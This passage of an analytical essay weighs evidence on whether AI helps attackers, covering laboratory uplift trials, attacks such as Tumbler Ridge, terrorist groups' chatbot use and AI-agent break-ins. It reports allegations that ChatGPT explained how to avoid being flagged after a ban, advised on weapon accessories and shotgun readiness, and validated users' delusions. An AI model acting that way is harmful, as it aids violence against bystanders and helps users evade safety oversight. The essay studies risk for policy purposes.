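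AI gave no advantage on one collection, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from finding the right source. However, a mistake in the instructions and some model refusals also affected this collection.

### Work in a laboratory

Accurate answers may not help someone with no hands-on laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-day pilot with ten such people, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 completed a common procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

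After a second attempt, four of the five people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the internet group, but the individual results it describes add up to two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

The nonprofit Active Site ran a far larger trial from June to August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

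Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval includes both a fall to a quarter of the success rate without AI and a rise to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

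Other measurements favoured AI slightly. In a task that involved growing human cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

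Most specialists had expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it. After seeing the results, the group expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models.

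That forecast may be too low, given a later check of the trial's laboratory notebooks by researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that in one core task, only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used both the right materials and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen the right materials, so with only 12 successes, clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

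People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% could be too high for everyone else. Even so, many people failed at a step they could have solved on a computer, often after getting wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that tacit knowledge stops novices than it first seemed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard.

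### How old the tested models are

| Trial | Participants | AI tested | Age in December 2026 | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Models from summer 2023 | Over 3 years | No significant difference in plans |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Nearly 4 years | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic | Very small groups of novices | Claude Opus 4 | About 1½ years | Plans scored 2.53 times as high |
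| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | o1 | About 2 years | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | About 1½ years | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | About 1½ years | About 17% accuracy, against 5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with some training | Unnamed Amazon model | Unknown | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
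| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A few novices | Beam | New | Lower scores than with Kimi K3 |

Good trials take longer to run than developers take to release new models. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, writes in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each.

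Developers can test new models without human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra interprets raw laboratory data better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This result makes the older trials less informative about current models, but it doesn't measure how much a novice would gain.

### Why the results depend on the task

Zhang and colleagues found large gains, while Hong and colleagues found almost none. Both tested models from mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain the difference in results.

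A novice can copy a model's answer to a computer-based problem without understanding it, but laboratory work requires them to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful help. One error can set the work back by days. Many of Active Site's participants needed to see the work done, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

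Scoring rules add to the difference. Written plans earn marks for detail, and AI produces a lot of it. OpenAI suspected that this explained part of the gain in its trial, because people who search the web don't write down everything they find. Active Site's main measure gave no credit for partial progress, so it couldn't detect help that got people through most of the task but not all of it.

Researchers don't yet know how to predict real laboratory capability from AI test scores. The Hewlett Foundation has given $3.4 million for a study of how closely the two correspond, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

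### What the trials hold fixed

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. They faced no risk of arrest and had no need to hide their work from the people they lived with. Gupta and colleagues even supplied a motive, giving each participant a page about an invented attacker, including his life history and grievances, along with a weapon, a target and a budget.

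In routine activity theory's terms, a trial gives both groups the same motivation and opportunity, so any difference between them should come from capability. In the product model, that difference measures how AI changes the share of people able to do something, but not how many are willing or how many get past the people who might stop them.

This makes trials a good way to measure capability but a poor guide to what would happen outside them. Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the real effect. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic as saying of its own tests that it is also "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

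### Why real uplift could be smaller

Someone planning an attack has to find materials and a place to work without alarming anyone. Active Site's trial left these problems out. It also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

When a trial leaves out a step, the effect on its results depends on whether AI helps with that step. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles the share of people who can do the laboratory work from 5% to 10%, but only one person in ten can get the materials. Then AI raises the share who finish from 0.5% to 1%. The success rate still doubles, but AI adds one success for every 200 people who try, instead of the one in 20 that a trial of the laboratory work alone would show. If AI also doubled the share who could get materials, 2% would finish, four times the rate without AI. So a trial that covers only the laboratory work exaggerates the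 number of extra successes but may understate the ratio.

The internet-only group may also have had fewer ways to learn than a real attacker without AI. Active Site blocked email and chat, and barred participants from posting questions online or studying at home. A real attacker could take a course or ask someone knowledgeable, although asking might give him away. If such help is a good substitute for AI, trials that exclude it overstate uplift.

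Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, some of which began at eight in the morning. Few people would work so steadily on an unpaid, frustrating project that could put them in prison. If most plotters give up within two weeks, they never receive help that would have mattered in the seventh.

### Why real uplift could be larger

Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. The wage kept people coming, but it may not have made them try very hard. Someone as persistent as Breivik would probably have got more out of the same models.

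He would also have had more time than the trial participants. Active Site's 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the planning trials run by OpenAI and Reflection allowed five hours. The forecasters in Righetti's GovAI report gave a science graduate a much better chance of recreating a virus after a year of effort than after three months. If AI mainly helps people get past one obstacle after another, a short trial will measure its help with only the first few.

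Participants also had little practice with AI. Active Site gave them four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work to it. More practice might have helped, but the evidence for this is weak, since participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Both laboratory trials recruited novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. An average is also a poor guide to exceptional people. If AI made one novice in a thousand dangerous, a trial with 77 people in the AI group would probably not include such a person.

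Finally, trials can't detect people who would start a plot only because AI made it look achievable, since everyone in a trial has already agreed to take part. In Active Site's trial, more participants began the tasks with AI than without it, which may be a sign of this effect.

There is less evidence that AI helps people persevere. Thirteen of the 77 people with AI and twelve of the 76 without it dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. In Zhang's trial, the answers people wrote with AI expressed more confidence but also more frustration. A trial that paid people the same whether or not they came back would be a better test of perseverance.

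## What has AI contributed to known plots, in skill and in willingness?

Real plots have no control group, but the people in them chose to attack, found their own materials and risked arrest. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has begun to collect the plots in which attackers used AI. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve. The researchers excluded the many sympathisers who only use AI to make or spread propaganda, because they wanted to know what AI adds to an attack itself.

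Little is publicly known about some of these cases. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that the teenager used AI in the planning. They have not disclosed what the teenager asked or whether the answers were useful.

Twelve plots in less than two years is a small number, given that Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* lists 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism-related arrests in the European Union in 2025 alone. ICCT also picked only plots in which somebody had used AI, so its collection has no plots without AI for comparison. We can learn from it what attackers want from a chatbot, but to judge whether the chatbot made a difference, we have to look at single cases and ask what the attacker would have done without it.

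### Four attacks in 2025

Five attacks have attracted most of the attention. Not all of them were terrorism, since some of the attackers had no clear political aim.

| Attack | What the attacker asked AI about | Weapon | Killed, apart from the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives, avoiding surveillance | Vehicle bomb | 0 |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Guns, ammunition, when the campus was busy | Guns | 2 |
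| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Explosives | Vehicle bomb | 0 |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Stabbing, hiding evidence, mass killings | Knife | 0 |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Guns, explosives, past shootings | Guns | 8 |

In Las Vegas, a suicidal man with long military experience blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and how to evade the authorities. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already public on the internet and warned against illegal activity. A soldier also has colleagues, manuals and training to draw on. The choice of vehicle and hotel made the attack famous and didn't depend on ChatGPT, and it's hard to find anything else in the attack that did.

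The man charged with the shooting at Florida State University asked more practical questions. *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026) quotes Florida's attorney general as saying that the suspect asked which gun and ammunition to use and when he would encounter the most people on campus. OpenAI again answered that anyone could find such facts online. That is certainly true of the busy hours at a student union, which any student can observe.

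His last question is more troubling. Mother Jones recounts that, according to chat logs obtained by a local television station, he asked about three minutes before the shooting began how to make a shotgun ready to fire. He could have learned the same thing from a manual or a video, but more slowly, and a man who stands on a campus with a gun he can't work may be noticed or lose his nerve while he looks. So this is the clearest instance in which AI may have removed an obstacle during an attack. The obstacle was small, though, because he had also brought a handgun and, having come that far, would probably have used it.

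In Palm Springs, a man bombed a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. US prosecutors said records from an AI chat application showed him researching explosives. They also charged an acquaintance with sending him a large quantity of a chemical for the bomb, and said the two had run experiments together in a garage. If the prosecutors were right, he had the materials and the practice partner that lone bombers usually lack. Even good answers from a chatbot would have been useless to him without the chemical, and instructions for using it had circulated for decades.

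In the Finnish case, the oddest of the four, a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala. All three survived. Mother Jones, citing a CNN report on the court documents, describes nearly four months of preparation with ChatGPT and hundreds of queries. A knife attack doesn't require four months of instruction, so the queries look more like rehearsal than a search for missing skill. The rehearsal may have helped sustain his obsession, as a friend who shared it might have done. But he might also have stayed obsessed without ChatGPT and filled a notebook instead, and the logs are consistent with both explanations.

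All ten deaths in the table came from guns, and neither bomb killed a bystander. Guns also caused nearly all the deaths in attacks by European lone actors between 2000 and 2014, before attackers could consult a chatbot. Five attacks show no sign yet of a change in this pattern, but they are far too few to rule one out.

### Tumbler Ridge

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, is the deadliest of the five and the one in which the AI company knew the most beforehand. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, took two guns from her home and killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother, according to The New York Times (2026). She then went to her former school, killed five pupils and an educational assistant, and killed herself.

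Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and closed the account instead. The Wall Street Journal first reported this after the attack, and OpenAI has confirmed the sequence of events.

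Closing the account achieved very little, because Van Rootselaar opened another that was free and identical. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the second account only after the police had made her name public. A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people who plan violence often get past such bans and carry on.

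How she used the second account is less certain. In September, Mark Follman of Mother Jones published an account of the chats, summarised in Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). Follman says he reviewed significant portions of the chat history. He reports that it contained long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and discussion of firearms and explosives. He also reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused to continue but had explained how to avoid being flagged again, and that on the day of the attack she was asking what times school shootings happen. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that the article does not disclose its sources, and OpenAI has declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.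 In late November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described another media report alleging that ChatGPT gave her advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories.

Other claims come from lawsuits, and no court has yet ruled on them. Families and survivors filed seven suits against OpenAI in April and thirty more in September, arguing that the company should have called the police when it closed the first account. British Columbia also sued, on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, reports that the province alleges safety staff recommended contacting the police, but chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI refused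 to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province also says OpenAI has refused to hand over the chat history.

The case that AI gave the attacker a skill she lacked is weak, even on the worst account of the chats. She used guns that were already in the house and a method that school shooters had used many times before. As a former pupil, she could know when the classrooms were full without asking a chatbot. Advice about an accessory would matter only if she made one and used it.

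The case that ChatGPT affected her willingness is stronger, but public information can't prove it. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the chatbot as apparently a close confidant in the weeks and months before the murders. But Van Rootselaar's troubles began earlier. She had been suicidal and involuntarily hospitalized, had left school years before, and had spent much of her time online with violent and extremist material. In 2023, police went to the house after she started a fire. With that history, she might have carried out the attack without ChatGPT.

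OpenAI and the police each had information that might have helped stop her. In one respect OpenAI was as close to her as one of Felson's handlers, because its staff had read things she may have told nobody else, but it had no bond with her and knew only what she typed. The police knew about the fire and had once taken guns from the home and later returned them (the attack involved different guns), but they didn't know about the chats. If somebody had combined this information in June 2025, officers might have removed the guns she eventually used, which would have greatly reduced her opportunity. Or they might have made one more visit that changed nothing. OpenAI says that it would report the same account today. A coroner's inquest will examine AI's role, how she got the weapons and what mental health care was available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest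 into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

### Does AI only make attackers quicker?

These cases mostly fit a sceptical argument that some terrorism researchers put forward in the spring of 2026. They accept that attackers use generative AI and will use it more, but they think it makes existing work more efficient and gives attackers few new abilities. People could already study a target from home with a search engine and online maps. Chatbots still make things up, which is dangerous for someone building a bomb, and using one can leave evidence for the police. The sceptics also recall that politicians in the 2000s warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, while terrorists turned to knives and cars.

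Broekaert and Clarke, who write on the Islamic State's use of new tools, cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists adopt technology that is cheap, simple, easy to conceal and sold in shops. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, for example, used smart glasses for reconnaissance. If the theory is right, attackers are unlikely to adopt exotic weapons but will quickly adopt chatbots, which are about as cheap and simple as a technology can be.

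A tool that only makes plotting more efficient, without teaching anyone anything new, can still raise the number of attacks. More people will complete a short plot than a long one, and a short plot leaves less time for a parent or flatmate to become alarmed. OpenAI's defence that its answers were available elsewhere does not rule out uplift either. Uplift depends on what this particular person would have found, understood and trusted without the chatbot, and he might have given up searching.

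None of the attacks in the table shows that this happened. Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Florida State University all fit the sceptics' view fairly well. The sceptics have more trouble explaining the evidence from groups, most of which became public after they made their argument.

### What an organisation can do with the same advice

Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, has split into two factions, one of them the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge studied the movement's use of AI for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026). She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, and found that both factions used AI for weapons, tactics, operational security and reviews of past missions.

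According to a news report quoted in CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, foreign jihadist networks gave Nigerian groups their first AI training, and the groups now have AI teams of trusted bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the tools. One former fighter told Juelich why they used AI: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

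One episode suggests that he was only partly right. A defensive trench had stopped an assault on a military base, and the fighters had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over gaps. Arise News reports that they gave a chatbot the details of their motorcycles and the distance, and it produced steps to follow. Mechanics altered the motorcycles, and the riders practised. The Decoder adds that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

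The advice was nowhere near enough, but the group had mechanics to act on it and enough riders to lose eighteen men and still end up with eight who had the skill. A lone actor usually has no mechanic and nobody to replace him, and his first serious mistake may end his attempt. The same chatbot answer can therefore help an organisation a good deal and a lone actor hardly at all. This helps to reconcile Juelich's findings with the laboratory trials, in which novices often failed to turn advice into results. The bomb-makers and engineers she describes already knew enough to ask a good question and notice a bad answer.

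Her evidence is limited to what former members remember and choose to tell a researcher, and they may credit AI with improvements that came from years of fighting. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* recounts one man's claim that ISWAP learned from AI-assisted analysis to send out smaller, better-coordinated units rather than large numbers of fighters. But commanders have been learning the same lesson from casualties since machine guns came into use. Nobody has compared the factions' attacks before and after they started using AI.

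However, the interviews may understate what such a group could do now. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. Either way, the interviewees had already left the group, so they were describing older and much weaker models than today's. Some told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. She takes this as a warning, although the group's use of AI has stayed conventional.

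In a second case, a car exploded near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, killing a number of people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The sceptics would have to worry about a case like this because people died. But Indian police said that several of the suspects were doctors, who could presumably have read up on chemistry without help. Their research with ChatGPT also doesn't prove that they used its answers to build the bomb.

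The sceptics' argument therefore holds for lone actors but looks weaker for organisations. Even there, Juelich mostly describes improvements to things Boko Haram already did. The motorcycle jump comes closest to a new ability, but developing it took a workshop and a training ground, and eighteen people died in the process.

### Can a chatbot make someone more willing?

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had come with a loaded crossbow to kill the Queen. He had discussed his plan with Sarai, a chatbot companion he regarded as his girlfriend, and its replies were admiring. A court later convicted him of treason.

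Chail, the standard example of AI as a radicaliser, can't have got the idea for his attack from his chatbot, Sarai. He started using it only a few weeks before the attack, and earlier that year he had already applied for jobs that might have brought him near the royal family. He was also mentally ill. He didn't need technical help with a crossbow, so if the chatbot contributed anything, it contributed to his willingness. It may have helped him to go through with the attack, which is perhaps the harder part for a man alone with a plan. Spaaij, in research on why lone attacks stay rare, thought that having nobody to help with the fear was one of the things that stopped people.

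Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, has warned that chatbots could radicalise people. An article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, examined how much evidence he had for this. Sceptics argue more generally that people ignore most of what they read, resist most attempts to change their minds, and usually come to violence through other people. This is a good argument against the fear that AI propaganda will convert strangers by the thousand. It is less convincing about somebody who has already half decided and goes back to the same chatbot every night because it agrees with him, since he isn't resisting persuasion.

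Professional threat assessors say they are meeting such users. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, describes "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation of their feelings and, in the same conversation, can research weapons and make a plan. Another assessor, with psychiatric expertise, described half a dozen recent cases to Mother Jones, most of them in workplaces. He said that technical information gave insecure people a feeling of power and of getting away with something.

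If he is right, capability and motivation are harder to separate than they appear in the product model. An AI's answer about a rifle might make a man more likely to use the rifle because he now feels capable of it, even if the answer contains only facts that a search engine would have given him without the encouragement.

These are experts' impressions, however, drawn from confidential cases that outsiders can't check. Assessors see only the people who have frightened somebody, not the much larger number who say dark things to a chatbot and do nothing further. One assessor told Mother Jones that individual examples don't prove the technology alone can cause violence, since a shooter's motives are complex.

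Lawsuits make stronger claims. One alleges that ChatGPT fed the paranoid beliefs of a Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in August 2025. Another alleges that Google's Gemini sent a Florida man on delusional missions, including an armed trip that nearly became a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. Google says that its safeguards generally perform well but aren't perfect. If these allegations hold up, the chatbots went along with the men's delusions. This differs from radicalisation in the usual sense because the men had no ideology for a chatbot to reinforce.

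*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, examines the more ordinary route. It recommends safety testing over longer and escalating conversations, which makes sense if the danger builds up over many agreeable replies. It also recommends that developers build systems that help prevent radicalisation, and there is some reason to think this could work.

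The reason comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In the best known, published in Science in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it, point by point, over three rounds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still down two months later, which is a large effect for people who were thought to be unmoved by facts.

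The experiments show that conversation with a chatbot can weaken beliefs that people hold firmly, and I would expect, on that evidence, that it can strengthen them too. They are not evidence that chatbots make attacks less likely. Hardly any of the participants can have been planning violence, and somebody may give up a theory about the moon landings more readily than a grievance he has built his life around. More importantly, the researchers had instructed the model to disagree. Companion chatbots sell because they are pleasant, and a man who wants approval for his plan can stop using one that argues with him.

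### Why the cases can't give a rate

The title of Broekaert and Webber (2025), *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, is easy to misread, because more use of AI in plots does not mean more plots. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million users by the spring of 2026, and attackers use popular products like everyone else. Suppose that a country has 100 plotters a year and that the share of people who use chatbots rises from 10% to 60% (the numbers are invented). If plotters use chatbots at the same rate as everyone else, the number of AI-linked plots rises from 10 to 60, even if AI has no effect on any of them. A count of plots that involved a smartphone would have risen just as steeply a decade earlier.

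Attackers' planning has also become easier to trace. A man who discussed his plan with a friend in 1995, or looked something up in a library, often left nothing for investigators to find. Chat logs record each question and the time it was asked. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) notes that security agencies rarely explain how attackers used AI, but that chat logs increasingly turn up in court files. The number of AI-linked cases will rise partly because prosecutors will look for these logs more routinely.

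Some of the errors are in the opposite direction, because the known cases leave out some uses of AI. People can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can see what they ask. ChatGPT's corporate customers, with more than nine million users, have contracts that mostly prevent OpenAI from seeing their conversations, and an AI expert with knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that this was often a "total blind spot". The plotters we know about may be the careless ones. Cases in which a chatbot's refusal made somebody give up, or its advice sent him to a doctor, also go unreported because no attack took place.

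Nobody has assembled a usable comparison of similar plotters who did and didn't use AI, but some simpler figures would still be worth tracking. If chatbots are supplying skill that lone actors lacked, a larger share of bomb plots should become attacks than in the European data from before 2015, and those attacks should kill more people. More plotters should also try weapons that are difficult to make. If chatbots mainly increase willingness, we should expect more knife and gun attacks by people who had talked about little besides attacking for months, and no improvement in the bombs.

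## Is cybercrime different?

Violent attacks by lone actors are so rare that it may take many years to see whether AI has changed how often they occur. Cybercrime happens every day, so an effect should show up sooner. There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. The usual motive is money, which many people want. A thief can reach computers in any country without anyone at the target seeing him. Arrest is unlikely, or at least hackers tend to think so. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) cites an earlier argument that hacking spreads among young people partly because it seems to carry little risk.

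Cybercrime has plenty of likely offenders and suitable targets, and few capable guardians. If lack of skill is what holds people back, AI help should produce far more extra crime in cybercrime than among lone attackers, because in the product model a rise in the able share adds more crimes when the other shares are large.

### What hackers wrote on their forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, tested something close to this prediction. They collected 97,895 AI-related discussion threads from underground forums, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025, and coded 3,203 of them by hand. They drew 600 of these at random and used a language model to select the rest by searching for discussion of "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and AI writes it. The model-selected threads alone would have misled them about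 how common long discussions of AI coding were, because these were rare in the random samples.

The researchers found little sign that AI had enabled unskilled people to take up cybercrime. Forum users who could already program saved time on ordinary coding. Beginners couldn't tell which part of a faulty program to fix, and ready-made scripts served them better. Chatbots advertised as built for crime drew excitement and requests for free access, but hardly any reports of success. People who claimed to have developed one admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT.

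AI had caught on mainly in schemes that need a lot of text or pictures, such as spam websites that earn advertising money, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Even there, many users complained of falling returns. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims because lonely people could now talk to chatbots instead. This matters for the prediction because a profit motive weakens as a crime gets easier and more people compete for the same victims, while someone who wants to kill for a cause still has a reason to do it when others have the same idea.

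Dupont and colleagues studied fewer conversations than Hughes and colleagues but had better access. Some of their 21 forums admit members only by invitation or after vetting, whereas Hughes and colleagues used forums anyone could join. Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare, a company that monitors crime forums and employs one of the three researchers. Flare's AI search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages.

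Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity stage". Forum members discussed 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice. They thought AI was more promising for fraud than for writing malicious software. Nearly a third of the conversations showed a high level of technical expertise, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the hesitation.

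Forum posts are imperfect evidence about crime, because someone who has found a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it, and some posters are security analysts pretending to be criminals. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were working well, other people would be selling tools and guides based on it, and they found almost none. That argument is fair for tools that need adapting but weaker for a commercial product that works without changes, since there is nothing left to sell. In fact, when forum users asked for certain automated tools, others told them to use the mainstream AI companies' products.

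### A jump in reports after ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked at reports of crime instead of conversations about it. They took weekly counts from two public websites. On AbuseIPDB, people who run computer networks report internet addresses that attack or pester their systems. On Chainabuse, people report cryptocurrency scams. For each website, they estimated how the count changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022:

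weekly reports = starting level + trend × weeks + jump at release + change in trend × weeks since release

The expected levels in the table are calculated from their estimates.

| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Total reports | 464 million | 281,115 |
| Weekly level expected at the release without a jump | About 4.6 million | About 950 |
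| Estimated jump | 1.12 million | 722 |
| 95% confidence interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1.61 million | 416 to 1,028 |

Reports of malicious addresses jumped by about a quarter and reports of scams by about three quarters. Both jumps remained statistically significant after Luu and Samuel adjusted for the tendency of busy weeks to follow one another and, for scams, the price of Bitcoin. Scam reports also seemed to grow faster after the release, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustments.

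The jumps are weak evidence that ChatGPT caused more crime, because other changes at about the same time could have produced the same numbers. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, for example, which may have attracted scammers and made investors quicker to report them. Reports to a website also increase when more people hear of it or connect their security software to it. A comparison series, such as reports of a crime that chatbots can't help with, would have helped rule out some of these explanations, but the study had none. Luu and Samuel themselves advise caution about inferring cause.

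The timing doesn't fit very well either. Criminals needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do, so its effect should have built up over months. Instead, reports of malicious addresses jumped and then, if anything, drifted down. The model tests for a break only on the date it is given, so a rise that began some weeks earlier or later could also appear as a jump on that date. On the forums, people were still complaining a year or two later that they couldn't get usable code from chatbots.

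### Break-ins with AI agents in 2026

Most of those complaints were about chatbots that gave advice or wrote pieces of code. AI agents carry out the work themselves, and in 2026 investigators caught several people using them.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking person or small group, apparently after money, got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network) in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon's security team, which investigated the campaign, rated the intruder's own skill as low to medium and judged that a campaign of this size would once have taken a larger and more skilled group.

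The break-ins depended on weak passwords. When an AI-written plan didn't match what the intruder found, he struggled to adapt it. He skipped well-defended networks and looked for weaker ones. So AI seems to have let him break into more badly guarded targets without making well-guarded ones any easier. Opportunity still limited him, and basic precautions would have stopped most of what he did.

In June, researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which another attacker instructed AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he breached 14 companies, often with vague requests that left the agent to work out the rest. Session records are better evidence than most because they show what the person contributed and what the agent did.

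A bigger case from the autumn is harder to interpret. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents try more than 1,200 websites and break into over 100. The hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades' experience in the field, was impressed by some of what the agents devised. But an expert can write short instructions too, and nobody has established how skilled this hacker was or how much data he took. The harm was clearer in a spree that the security company Gambit documented in September, in which agents helped thieves breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records.

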